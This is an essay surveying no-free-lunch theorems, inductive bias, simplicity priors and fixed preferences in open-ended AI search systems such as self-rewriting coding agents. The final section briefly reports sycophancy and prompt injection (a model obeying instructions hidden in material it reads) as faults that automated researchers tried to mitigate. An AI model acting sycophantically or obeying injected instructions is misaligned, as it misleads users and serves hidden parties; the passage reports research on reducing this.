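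The top row shows that one search can exclude more outcomes than another and still have higher entropy, so neither measure can replace the other. A search that never produces one outcome and gives the other 15 equal chances has an entropy of 3.91 bits. A search that produces one outcome half the time and shares the other half equally among the other 15 excludes nothing, but its entropy is only 2.95 bits.

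Lauw and colleagues use entropy to measure flexibility, meaning how readily a search changes its behaviour in response to new information. The name is misleading, because uniform random sampling ignores all information yet has the highest possible entropy. Suppose another search receives a different target each day and always hits it. If the 16 targets come up equally often, its choices pooled across days also have the highest possible entropy, although its entropy on any given day is zero. Lauw and colleagues give a related limit that uses the average entropy within each situation, but a critic still has to say which of the two averages the criticism concerns. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Overfitting and Underfitting* (2020) uses the trade-off to relate bias to a learner's capacity, roughly how much of its training data it can absorb, and its result also concerns an average over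 possible data.

### Three searches over 16 outcomes

These measures are easiest to compare on simple searches, where we can calculate them. Suppose a maze has stopping places numbered 1 to 16, and each search makes 16 tries. The aimed search goes to place 7 every time. The novelty search picks at random from the places it hasn't yet visited. The uniform search picks at random from all 16, regardless of which it has visited.

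| Search | Entropy of outcomes | Share it can never reach | Different places in 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed | 0 bits | 15/16, or 94% | 1 |
| Novelty | 4 bits | 0 | 16 |
| Uniform | 4 bits | 0 | 10.3 on average |

If we don't know what came before, the novelty search is equally likely to pick each place on any given try, so it has the same entropy as the uniform search. It differs only in how its picks depend on each other. By these two measures, the novelty search is as broad as possible and the aimed search is as narrow as possible.

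The aimed search can be narrow without excluding any place. If it went to place 7 on 85% of its tries and to each of the others on 1%, it could reach every place, but its entropy would be only 1.20 bits, about the same as that of a search with 2.3 equally likely outcomes.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure brings out what the novelty search does favour. With base-2 logarithms, so that the score is in bits, the goal "land on 7 as often as possible" predicts every pick of the aimed search, and it scores 4 bits on each try, or 64 in all. For the novelty search, suppose the goal is "land somewhere unvisited". On the first try, this is no help, because every place is unvisited. On the last try, only one place is left, so the goal predicts it with certainty. The total for the 16 tries is

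log₂(16/16) + log₂(16/15) + … + log₂(16/1) = 19.7 bits

The uniform search scores zero for either goal. The novelty search also scores zero for the goal of landing on 7 as often as possible, because it lands there once in 16 tries, just as the uniform search does on average.

If reaching the exit, 7, once during the run counts as success, the novelty search scores 0.64 bits, because it always gets there while the uniform search does so in only 64% of runs. But the novelty search scores the same for each of the other 15 places. It would be odd to say that all 16 were hidden targets when "somewhere unvisited" describes its behaviour much better.

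The aimed search also fits more than one goal. "Stay with what you have already visited" predicts every pick after the first and scores 60 bits, compared with 64 for "land on 7". More tries of the same kind would never separate these goals, but an experimenter could do so by forcing the first try to place 3. A search aimed at 7 would then move to 7, while one that avoids novelty would stay at 3. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like this may distinguish real goals from those that merely fit the behaviour under ordinary conditions.

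### Does breadth depend on the list?

One objection is that the way we list the outcomes can change which of two searches is broader. Suppose places 1 to 13 are in one big hall, and places 14, 15 and 16 are each in a room of their own. If we list the four rooms instead of the 16 places, the uniform search is no longer broad, because it lands in the hall 81% of the time. Its entropy is 0.99 bits out of a possible 2. A search that visits all four rooms equally often, and picks at random within the hall, has the full 2 bits on that list. But on the list of places, it has 2.93 bits and the uniform search has 4.

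Counting whole runs changes the result even more, and makes the novelty search look narrow. There are 16¹⁶ possible runs of 16 tries, and the novelty search can produce only those with no repeats. It excludes 99.9999% of all runs, while the uniform search excludes none. The novelty search's entropy over runs is 44.3 bits out of 64. But it is narrow only in that it never repeats a place. If it occasionally picked at random from all 16 places, it would no longer exclude any run.

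The objection is correct, but it doesn't make claims about breadth arbitrary. If a critic fixes the reference distribution first and keeps it when the list changes, merging outcomes can hide a bias but can't create one. If the reference is uniform sampling over the 16 places, then on the list of rooms the hall has a probability of 13/16 and each of the other rooms has 1/16. The uniform search matches this reference on both lists. The search that visits rooms equally often differs from it by 1.07 bits on both lists, according to the standard measure of the difference between distributions, which Lauw and colleagues also use. The ranking reversed earlier only because the reference changed along with the list.

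Some comparisons also hold no matter how we merge the places. The aimed search always yields a single entry, so its entropy is zero on every merged list, and neither of the other searches can have lower entropy. Merging also can't make the search reach a place it otherwise never reaches, although it can hide that the place is missing.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from similar problems that no measure of goal-directedness is objective, because it depends on the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. It does depend on that, but there can still be a fact of the matter once we choose what to measure against, just as there is a fact about whether a car is speeding once we measure its speed relative to the road. Critics who say that a search has a hidden objective usually imply which outcomes to use. Someone who says that novelty search is secretly looking for the exit is talking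 about places in the maze, so places are the right outcomes for testing that claim.

### When the charge says something

For the three searches over 16 places, the charge of having an objective comes out differently under different definitions:

| Having an objective means | Aimed | Novelty | Uniform | Charge against the novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising some function of the whole run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trivial |
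| Favouring a particular place | Yes | No | No | False |
| Excluding some places | Yes | No | No | False |
| Having a goal, stated beforehand, that predicts its picks better than chance | Yes | Yes | No | True and informative |

Premise (2) holds under the first definition, but only because the stone then has an objective too, whether or not it favours anything. Under the last definition, the critics are right about novelty search, and they learn that it will avoid repeating itself, unlike uniform sampling. This is much less informative than finding a hidden target would be, because it doesn't let them predict where in the maze the search will go.

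Real novelty searches are less tidy than this one, because walls, networks and behaviour descriptions all affect which places they reach. A critic can therefore use the second and third definitions to make testable criticisms of a particular experiment, and some may be correct. For example, if robots stopped near the exit more often than at other places that equally few networks can reach, and still did so after the experimenter moved the exit, that would be evidence of a target hidden in the sensors or the domain. A behaviour description that made most of the maze unreachable would show a narrow bias, whether or not the exit was in the remaining part. If tests find neither problem, we still can't tell from the word "biased" whether the search is closer to the aimed search, with 0 bits, or to the novelty search, with 4.

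## How broad a useful bias can be

One search can do better than another if two problems with the same values in different places are not equally likely. This condition is easy to meet, but it doesn't show which problems to expect. A useful bias has to favour problems that come up in practice, and to be broad it has to do this without assuming where the answer lies. Researchers have mostly studied a preference for problems that a short program could generate, and an expectation that similar inputs will give similar results.

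### A preference for simple problems

The Kolmogorov complexity of a record, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A thousand zeros have a low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A record of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a thousand bits, because no program can do much better than listing the tosses.

The universal distribution, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, gives simple records a higher probability. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, apply it to search. They give each function f from inputs X to values Y the probability

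m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f | X, Y))

Here K(f | X, Y) is the length of the shortest program that lists the values of f when given X and Y, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit of length halves the probability. A computer that ran random coin tosses as its program would produce roughly the same distribution. Everitt and colleagues argue that if an unknown program generated the problem, it is more natural to treat all programs alike than all functions alike, because nearly all functions are patternless.

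This bias is very broad. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives a precise statement for M, a closely related distribution over sequences:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) · ρ(x)

Here ρ can be any computable rule for assigning probabilities to sequences. If it takes 20 bits to describe ρ, M gives every sequence at least about a millionth of the probability that ρ gives it, however long the sequence is. Someone who uses M without knowing the right rule starts at a disadvantage, but that disadvantage is limited.

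Everitt and colleagues show that some searches do better than others under the universal distribution. They consider functions that are 1 at a single input, the "needle", and 0 everywhere else. A program that puts the needle at the first input need not get longer as the number of inputs grows. With 1,024 inputs, most other positions take about ten more bits to specify. These functions therefore have different probabilities, although relabelling the inputs turns any of them into any other, so the condition for no free lunch fails once the search space is large enough. They prove that searches then also differ in the average time they take to find the highest value.

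However, the gain can be small. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs, and it takes 5 bits to put the needle at input 1 and 15 bits to put it at any other input. Input 1 is then 1,024 times as likely as each of the others, but the other 1,023 together are almost exactly as likely as input 1. A search that starts with input 1 succeeds immediately about half the time, and otherwise it has to try the rest. It takes 257 tries on average, compared with 512.5 for a blind search without repeats. With about a million inputs, specifying any position other than input 1 takes 20 extra bits instead of 10, and the averages become about 262,000 and 524,000. The search is still only about twice as fast as a blind one.

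Everitt and colleagues prove that the average time grows in proportion to the number of inputs for every search method, including those that no computer could run. This is because the universal distribution is broad enough to give a fixed share of its probability to needles in random places, which no method finds quickly. They also give a separate proof for methods that a computer can run. A short program can simulate such a method on every function and print the function on which the method does worst. That function is therefore simple, so the universal distribution gives it non-negligible probability.

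They warn against reading too much into this, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny. For a search method that takes 100 bits to describe, their proof guarantees only a constant of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so practical differences could still be large. The size of the benefit also depends on how it is measured. In the example with 1,024 inputs, the preference for simplicity only halves the average time, but it raises the chance of success on the first try from about 0.1% to 50%.

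A bias toward simplicity helps much more with prediction than with search. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, cite a proof that a predictor using Solomonoff's distribution, given a sequence of 0s and 1s generated by a program, makes at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity in mistakes. A predictor sees the right answer after every guess, whereas each miss in a search for the needle rules out only one location.

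### Are real data simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested whether real data have the kind of simplicity that a learner could exploit by using a trained classifier to compress the labels in a dataset. Suppose two people have the same 10,000 pictures, and one wants to send the other the labels, which come from ten categories. Listing them takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits per label, which is about 33,200 bits in total. If both people have a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of one half, a standard code needs only one bit per label, or 10,000 bits in total. The labels are therefore compressible if the classifier itself takes up less than about 23,200 bits.

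Random labels can almost never be compressed much. The chance that a random string of bits can be compressed by k bits or more is at most 2^(1 − k), so saving even 100 bits by luck is practically impossible. Goldblum and colleagues achieved large savings on two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on most of the data tables they tried. They conclude that real datasets look nothing like the uniform samples in the no-free-lunch theorems.

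These datasets aren't a random sample of problems, since people tend to collect and publish data they expect to contain a pattern. This selection matters less if the question is whether learning can work on the problems people choose to study.

Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks prefer simple data. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on web links, turned each column into a pixel, and trained small image-recognition networks on the results. These networks are built to find patterns among neighbouring pixels, and they still performed well even though such patterns mean nothing when the pixels are columns of a table. A guaranteed upper limit on their error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their actual error rates, so a preference for simplicity could account for most of their success.

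The language model GPT-3 showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of its shortest formula. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, assigned simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

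GPT-3 might have learned to favour simple sequences from human writing, but untrained copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, favoured them too. The GPT-2 test used sequences of ten 0s and 1s, and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that generates it when repeated, so it missed some simple patterns. For example, a sequence with 1s only in positions 1, 4 and 9 follows an easy rule, since those are the square numbers, but it scores 8 out of 10 for complexity because it has no short repeating block. The result therefore shows that untrained networks favour repetition, which is only one kind of simple pattern.

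### Preferring without excluding

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) recommends giving a very flexible learner a soft inductive bias, meaning a preference for simple solutions, instead of restricting what the learner can represent.

His main example is fitting a curve to points. The learner can use high powers of x, but pays a penalty that grows with the power:

penalty = Σ γʲ · wⱼ²

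Here wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ, and γ is a number greater than 1. Suppose γ is 10 and the data are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all three, and so does the curve y = x³ − 3x² + 3x. The line's penalty is 10 and the curve's is 1,990, so the learner chooses the line. If a point at (3, 9) is added, the curve still fits perfectly but the line misses by 6. With enough weight on fitting the data, the learner will switch to the curve, which a learner restricted to straight lines couldn't do.

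Wilson compared a flexible learner of this kind with a rigid one and with an equally flexible one that had no such penalty. He tested them on three problems of differing complexity and averaged the results over 100 fits. The learner with the soft bias did at least as well as the others on every problem and with every amount of data. He also describes work on molecular data, where rotating a molecule shouldn't change the answer. A soft preference for solutions with this symmetry worked as well as building the symmetry in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

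A simplicity bias also gives a guarantee about new cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √((K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples and K is the complexity of the learner's solution. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a solution that takes 1,000 bits to describe can do at most about 8 percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. If it takes 100,000 bits, the margin is about 83 points, which is useless. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error for a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. The number of parameters in a network therefore doesn't determine its complexity, because the trained network may compress to a small file.

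After training, larger networks can often be compressed into smaller files than small networks can. Wilson concludes that a more flexible network can also have a stronger bias. This is consistent with the limit that Lauw and colleagues proved on combining strong bias with high entropy, because a flexible network can represent many solutions without being equally likely to produce each one.

Wilson goes further and calls restrictions unnecessary. That may be right as an ideal, but existing networks have restrictions. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input and so can't carry out some very simple procedures. A transformer's bias is therefore not a pure preference for short programs.

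### Simple for which computer?

K depends on the programming language or computer, so the universal distribution does too. In the needle example, someone could build a computer on which the shortest program puts the needle at input 619. Input 619 would then count as simple, and a search that relied on this computer would try it first. If the needle was at input 1 half the time, the search would do no better than blind search.

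Leike and Hutter note that, for prediction, changing the computer that defines the prior changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. But they prove that this limit doesn't hold for an agent whose actions affect what it learns. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent's prior gives a weight of 0.91 to a world where departing from a certain routine means no reward ever again. The remaining 0.09 is spread over all the worlds that a program could generate. If the agent expects 0.2 from the routine, it will never depart from it, because it expects at most 0.09 from departing. It therefore never discovers that departing wouldn't end its rewards. Leike and Hutter show that some choice of computer produces a prior like this for any routine that a program can carry out.

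They consider such computers unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to accept a computer only if it and a standard computer can each imitate the other with a short extra program. But the computer in the example needs only about 4 extra bits to imitate the standard one, and the standard one can imitate it with a fairly short program if the routine is simple, such as doing nothing. The proposal also still requires someone to choose the standard computer.

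*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a predictor's guarantee allows very bad decisions, because the number of mistakes on any particular sequence, though finite, can be arbitrarily large. A search with only a few tries might use them all before the evidence corrected a bad prior.

Leike and Hutter suggest that an agent can partly overcome a bad prior by exploring more than is optimal under that prior. This is a reason to include something like novelty search even in a system that has an objective. But they warn that the known method requires the agent to take actions it has good reason to think are extremely damaging or dangerous.

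No program can compute the universal distribution either, because none can compute K for every record. A compressed file still gives an upper limit on complexity, so it can show that a dataset is simple but not that it is complicated. An ordinary file compressor would find no pattern in the first million digits of π, although a short program can print them. Researchers therefore use particular compressors and networks instead, whose biases are narrower, and have to check how well those suit the data.

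### Similar inputs, similar results

Locality, the tendency of similar inputs to give similar results, is a different bias from simplicity. The rule "1 if the string contains an even number of 1s, otherwise 0" is short, but changing any single character reverses the result. A path that goes up or down by a metre at each step according to a coin toss always has similar heights at neighbouring points, but a thousand steps take about a thousand bits to describe.

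Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, use a simplified model of evolution to show the effect of locality. An organism has a DNA sequence of 1,000 bases, each A, C, G or T, so 3,000 other sequences differ from it in one base. At each step the organism moves to the fittest of these neighbours, if any is fitter than its present sequence.

Felsenstein and English first consider a "white noise" landscape, where neighbouring sequences have unrelated fitnesses. After one step, the organism is 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have the fittest sequence. In simulations, it typically stopped at a sequence fitter than 99.98% of all sequences. By the time it stops, the organism has compared at least 3,001 sequences. The best of about 5,000 random draws would also beat 99.98% of sequences on average, so the no-free-lunch theorem still holds here, though they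 treat the results as evidence that selection does far better than chance even on white noise.

On a smooth landscape, the organism can do far better than any number of random draws that a computer could make. Suppose fitness is the number of bases that match some ideal sequence. A random sequence has about 750 wrong bases, and each step corrects one, so the organism reaches the ideal sequence after about 750 steps. By then it has compared a little over two million of the roughly 10⁶⁰² possible sequences. This gain is far greater than the one that the preference for simplicity guaranteed in the needle example.

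This procedure works equally well whichever sequence is ideal. Averaged over all possible ideals, the organism favours no particular sequence, much like the treasure hunter whose notes could lead to any cell. Its bias is towards a kind of landscape. That bias is narrow, because hardly any of the possible landscapes are this smooth, but it still allows any sequence to be the target.

Locality doesn't guarantee that a search will succeed. A needle function is almost smooth, since nearly all neighbouring inputs have the same value, but those equal values don't show which direction to search in. In the deceptive maze, the distance to the exit changes gradually as a robot moves, yet reducing that distance leads the robot into a dead end. Locality helps a search for improvement only if improvements usually continue in the same direction.

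### The search for a search

The need for a suitable bias raises the question of where that bias comes from. In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) argue that finding a good search is exponentially harder than the original problem. They describe a search only by the probability it gives to each outcome. For a grid of 16 squares with one target, a search is any list of 16 probabilities that add up to 1, and blind search gives the target a probability of 1/16.

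They treat all such lists as equally likely. With K outcomes, the chance that a randomly drawn search gives the target a probability of at least q is

(1 − q)^(K − 1)

For 16 squares and q = 1/2, this is (1/2)¹⁵, or 1 in 32,768. Finding a search with an even chance of success therefore looks much harder than finding the target by guessing, which has a 1 in 16 chance.

The mathematics is correct, but the exponential difficulty depends on spreading probability evenly over all lists. The result changes if we draw from a different set of searches:

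| How the search is drawn | Average success | Chance that it succeeds at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly from all lists of probabilities | 1/16 | 1 in 32,768 |
| Evenly from searches that always pick one square | 1/16 | 1 in 16 |
| Evenly from searches that pick between two squares | 1/16 | 1 in 8 |

None of these three ways of drawing a search favours any square. Dembski and Marks's conclusion about the average holds for all of them, but the exponential penalty appears only in the first. An average of 1/16 implies only that at most one search in eight succeeds at least half the time.

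Dembski and Marks justify their choice by the principle of insufficient reason, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no information distinguishes them. But a uniform distribution can be a strong assumption. *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* gives the example of images, where a uniform prior makes it almost certain that an image is just grey. If each of a million pixels is black or white at random, for instance, the chance that between 49.8% and 50.2% are black is over 99.99%. Someone who adopts this distribution because they know nothing about the image in effect rules out every photograph.

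The argument matters outside computer science because its supporters use it to defend intelligent design, the view that living things show evidence of a designer. Dembski was a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, which promotes that view. In his book *No Free Lunch* (2002), he argued from Wolpert and Macready's theorem that natural selection does no better than blind search unless somebody has matched it to its landscape. His later *Searching large spaces* concludes that chance processes can explain why a well-guided search succeeds but not where such a search came from.

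The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to that book in 2007 in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*. If all fitness functions were equally likely, changing a single base of DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, which would almost certainly produce no living creature. Häggström points out that human DNA mutates so often that none of us would then be alive. Real fitness landscapes must therefore have a great deal of locality. He sees no need for a designer to explain this, because similar causes have similar effects throughout nature. Dembski and Marks disputed his arguments and he answered them, according to *Häggström* (2007), a post on the evolution blog Panda's Thumb.

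Häggström wrote before the 2010 version of the theorem about searches for searches, which averages over lists of probabilities instead of landscapes. Felsenstein and English addressed a later version. They point out that most of the searches it counts ignore fitness, and some even seek out the least fit sequences. A process in which fitter organisms leave more offspring already belongs to a tiny minority of these searches, without anyone having to choose it. They add that ordinary physics makes landscapes smoother, because distant parts of a system usually affect each other only weakly. They consider why the laws of physics are like this to be a question for cosmologists.

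Dembski and Marks are right that beating blind search on a given target requires a match between the search and the problem. Their theorem doesn't show that such a match is hard to find. Even searching for a good bias can need little data. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing among 100 million learning methods by testing each on 20,000 examples. They calculate that, with a probability above 99%, the chosen method's error on new cases from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error. (Their formula gives 2.4 points, and 3.4 would be right for 10,000 examples.) The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of methods.

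This guarantee holds even if the labels are random. With two categories, every method will then be wrong on about half of new cases, and the test will show that. So the calculation shows that someone can recognise a good method with little data, though it may take a lot of computing time, provided the list contains one. Whether it does depends on the structure of the problem.

### General intelligence and self-improvement

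People have also used the no-free-lunch theorems to argue against general intelligence. In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet cited them to support the view that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems. He used this as one reason to doubt that an AI could set off an "intelligence explosion" by repeatedly improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that such an explosion is possible, replied that the theorems concern an average over mostly disordered worlds, whereas ours is highly ordered.

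The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis had a similar dispute in December 2025. LeCun argued that human intelligence is too specialised to count as general. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but said that brains are still extremely general.

LeCun supported his view by counting the ways to sort the optic nerve's signals into two classes. If the nerve has a million fibres that are each on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways. A brain that takes about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits to describe can carry out at most 2^(3 × 10¹⁵) of them, a negligible share. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the others are patternless lists far too long to write down in the observable universe, and a brain doesn't need them to recognise faces or read.

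The argument from no free lunch to the impossibility of general intelligence has three steps:

1. Averaged evenly over all possible problems, no method does better than any other.
2. The problems that an intelligent system faces are like an even sample of all possible problems.
3. So no system can be better than another across the problems it faces, and improving itself can't help.

The second step fails if the world is structured. Goldblum and colleagues agree, and say that the theorems "should play no part" in debates about how to build learning systems. That goes a little too far, since Wolpert's demand that people state their assumptions is still reasonable. But Goldblum and colleagues' evidence that real data are compressible is a good start on meeting that demand.

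Rejecting the second step doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. Chollet also argued, without relying on the theorems, that intelligence depends on a body, a culture and an environment. Some problems also stay hard for everyone. Guessing a password of 40 random bits takes about 550 billion attempts on average, however intelligent the guesser is, although a clever attacker may find a way to avoid guessing. In a structured world, one system can be better than another at a wide range of tasks. How far a system could improve itself depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't address.

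## Fixed preferences in current open-ended AI systems

Several recent AI systems search for programs, simulations or goals with little human direction, and their designers often call them open-ended. Each system has a part that proposes candidates, a part that scores them and a part that decides which to keep. Any part that a run can't change is a fixed preference. It can be as narrow as a list of coding tests or as broad as a rule against repetition.

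### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such an agent edit its own program. The agent could change its tools and working methods, but its language model stayed frozen. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only if it can prove the change is an improvement. Zhang and colleagues used tests instead of proof to judge the changes.

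The search starts from one agent that can run commands and edit files. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has. The parent reads the logs of its own tests, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

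Unlike the archive in novelty search, this archive uses no measure of how much agents differ. Zhang and colleagues describe its contents as "interestingly different stepping stones", but two agents with almost identical code could both enter. The variety comes from keeping weak agents and giving every agent some chance of becoming a parent.

After 80 rounds, the score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. It rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. A version without an archive, which always modified the latest working agent, did worse on both.

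Besides losing the archive, that version stopped using scores to choose parents, so after a bad change it had to continue from the worse agent. A fairer comparison would be with a search that always modifies the best agent so far. Such a search might have missed the final agent, because at two points in the SWE-bench run an agent scored below its parent and still led to better agents later. But these dips may be partly due to chance, since an agent that solves 40% of tasks in the long run will often score six percentage points higher or lower on a sample of 60.

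The run can't change the tests, the rule for entering the archive or the way parents are chosen. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this ties self-improvement to a single objective, unlike "true open-ended processes". The test score is part of the selection quantity described earlier, but the resulting bias is broader than the tests. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although the search had never used Polyglot tasks.

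*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places the Huxley-Gödel Machine next in this line of work. It chooses parents by how well their descendants do as well as by their own results. It draws each agent's rating at random from a distribution whose average is

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

where s and f are the numbers of tasks that the agent and its descendants have solved and failed. Suppose agent A has solved six tasks out of ten and has no descendants. Agent B has solved only four out of ten, but its descendants have solved 26 out of 30. A's average rating is 7/12, or 0.58, and B's is 31/42, or 0.74, so the search will usually modify B. This is a way to recognise stepping stones, but only after their descendants have passed coding tests.

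*Mendel Gödel Machine* keeps this rule and changes how the search makes its proposals. An agent can now base an edit on its attempts at two different tasks, or on how an agent from another line of descent handled the same task. The experimenters gave both searches the same starting agent, 200 test runs and 24 edits:

| Tasks | Start | Huxley | Mendel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, used in the search | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
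| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents evolved on Polyglot | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, agents evolved on Polyglot | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley agent gained 27 points on the tasks used in its search and almost nothing on the other two benchmarks, so what it learned was narrow. The Mendel agent improved on all three. Both searches used the same tests, so how broad the result is depends on how a search makes its proposals as well as on the scorer, although with so few runs luck could account for some of the difference.

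When the experimenters removed the comparison between lines of descent, the Polyglot score fell from 93.2% to 74.6%, which suggests that old agents are useful as evidence for new edits. But the reduced version still drew its parents from an archive, so the drop reflects only one use of the archive.

A search that can't change its tests will also keep favouring agents that pass them, even when the tests are faulty. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that this benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of its problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

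### Novelty measured by an image model

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, search for simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The method, called ASAL, can look for simulations whose images keep changing. It measures change with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns each image into a list of numbers. The score of a simulation is

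average over times T of (highest similarity between the image at T and any earlier image)

and a lower score counts as more open-ended. Suppose a simulation produces three images. The second has a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the third has similarities of 0.6 and 0.8 to the first and second. The score is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.85. A simulation that stands still scores 1.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to all the rule sets of the same type as the Game of Life. Each rule set determines whether a cell will be alive for every combination of nine possible numbers of living neighbours and two present states. That makes 18 yes-or-no choices and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 rule sets. Because they tested every one, no rule set was more likely to be proposed than any other, and the only preference came from the score. The Game of Life scored in the top 5%, so about 13,000 rule sets could have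 ranked above it.

Kumar and colleagues write that their definition "outsources the subjectivity of measuring open-endedness" to the representation. This is fair, since somebody still has to choose what counts as similar, and they chose CLIP. To test how much the choice matters, they ran a related search for simulations that differ from each other, using CLIP, DINOv2 (an image model trained without captions) and raw pixels. Judging the results by eye, they found CLIP slightly better than DINOv2, and both much better than pixels, at producing variety that people would recognise.

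This shows that the representation affects the outcome, but it doesn't measure which search was broader. They also plotted how far two simulations moved over time, one that did well with pixels and one that did well with CLIP. The second kept moving while the first settled. But they drew the plot in CLIP's representation, which is bound to favor the simulation chosen using CLIP.

CLIP's preferences and the family of simulations can't change during a run. Two simulations that work differently will count as the same if CLIP gives their images similar numbers. The starting point can add another preference. For Lenia, a continuous relative of the Game of Life, Kumar and colleagues centred the search on a pattern that an earlier researcher had found.

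### New rewards under an old survival rule

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) describe a system in which the objectives themselves evolve. Each candidate pairs a reward function with a policy. The reward function is a short program that awards points for what happens in a simulated environment, and the policy is a controller trained to collect as many of those points as it can. A language model acting as the Planner examines the whole population and decides which reward functions to change and how. A language model in a second role, the Mutator, writes the new reward functions as code.

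A pair survives only if no other policy scores higher on its reward and its own policy beats random actions. Suppose three policies get these scores:

| Policy trained to | Score for running | Score for jumping | Score for running smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Jump | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Run smoothly | 7 | 2 | 6 |

The first two pairs are kept. The third is discarded because the policy trained to run beats the third pair's own policy at running smoothly. The rule is a broad preference, much like a preference for unvisited places, because it doesn't refer to any particular behaviour. But it favours rewards that a fixed training method can learn in the time available. A run of the system can therefore produce new quantities for selecting policies, but it can't change the rule that chooses among them.

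Bolouri and colleagues tested this on a card game and three simulated bodies, with three runs of each. They measured diversity by how differently two policies scored across the population's rewards, averaged over all pairs. Final diversity was 0.38 with the full system, 0.22 without the Planner, and 0.16 when the Mutator wrote every new reward independently. As they acknowledge, they measured each population's diversity using that population's own rewards, so the rewards differed between methods.

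A second test evaluated each version of the system on the same ten card tasks, which the experimenters had fixed beforehand. A controller learned to switch between 15 evolved policies and competed with policies that had trained from scratch for twice as long. It won 62% of the comparisons when its policies came from the full system, 53% when they came from a version without the Planner, and 47% when they came from a version with independently written rewards. So the extra diversity helped modestly on tasks that the search hadn't seen.

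A critic looking for hidden objectives in this system can find them in its prompt instructions, which can't be rewritten during a run. The Planner is instructed to explore when diversity is low, so the search was aimed at one of the measures later used to evaluate it. The Mutator must keep its rewards simple and avoid duplicating earlier ones. The description of the card game also suggests objectives such as arranging cards in patterns, and one evolved reward was for putting cards in ascending order.

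### A novelty filter in front of a fixed score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to do alignment research, which tries to make AI models behave as their developers intend. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 one fault to mitigate at a time, such as sycophancy, which means giving in to a user's opinion instead of sticking to the truth. Each agent proposed a training method, used it on a small model for about half an hour, and received a score based on several benchmarks.

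For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one the method has closed. The score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which favours methods that help on every benchmark. A method that closes 40% of one gap and 10% of another scores √(0.4 × 0.1), or 20%, while one that closes 25% of both scores 25%. A method that fails to improve on even one benchmark scores zero.

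Using several benchmarks made a large difference. When the agents had only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks for the same fault, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 11.9% on the other.

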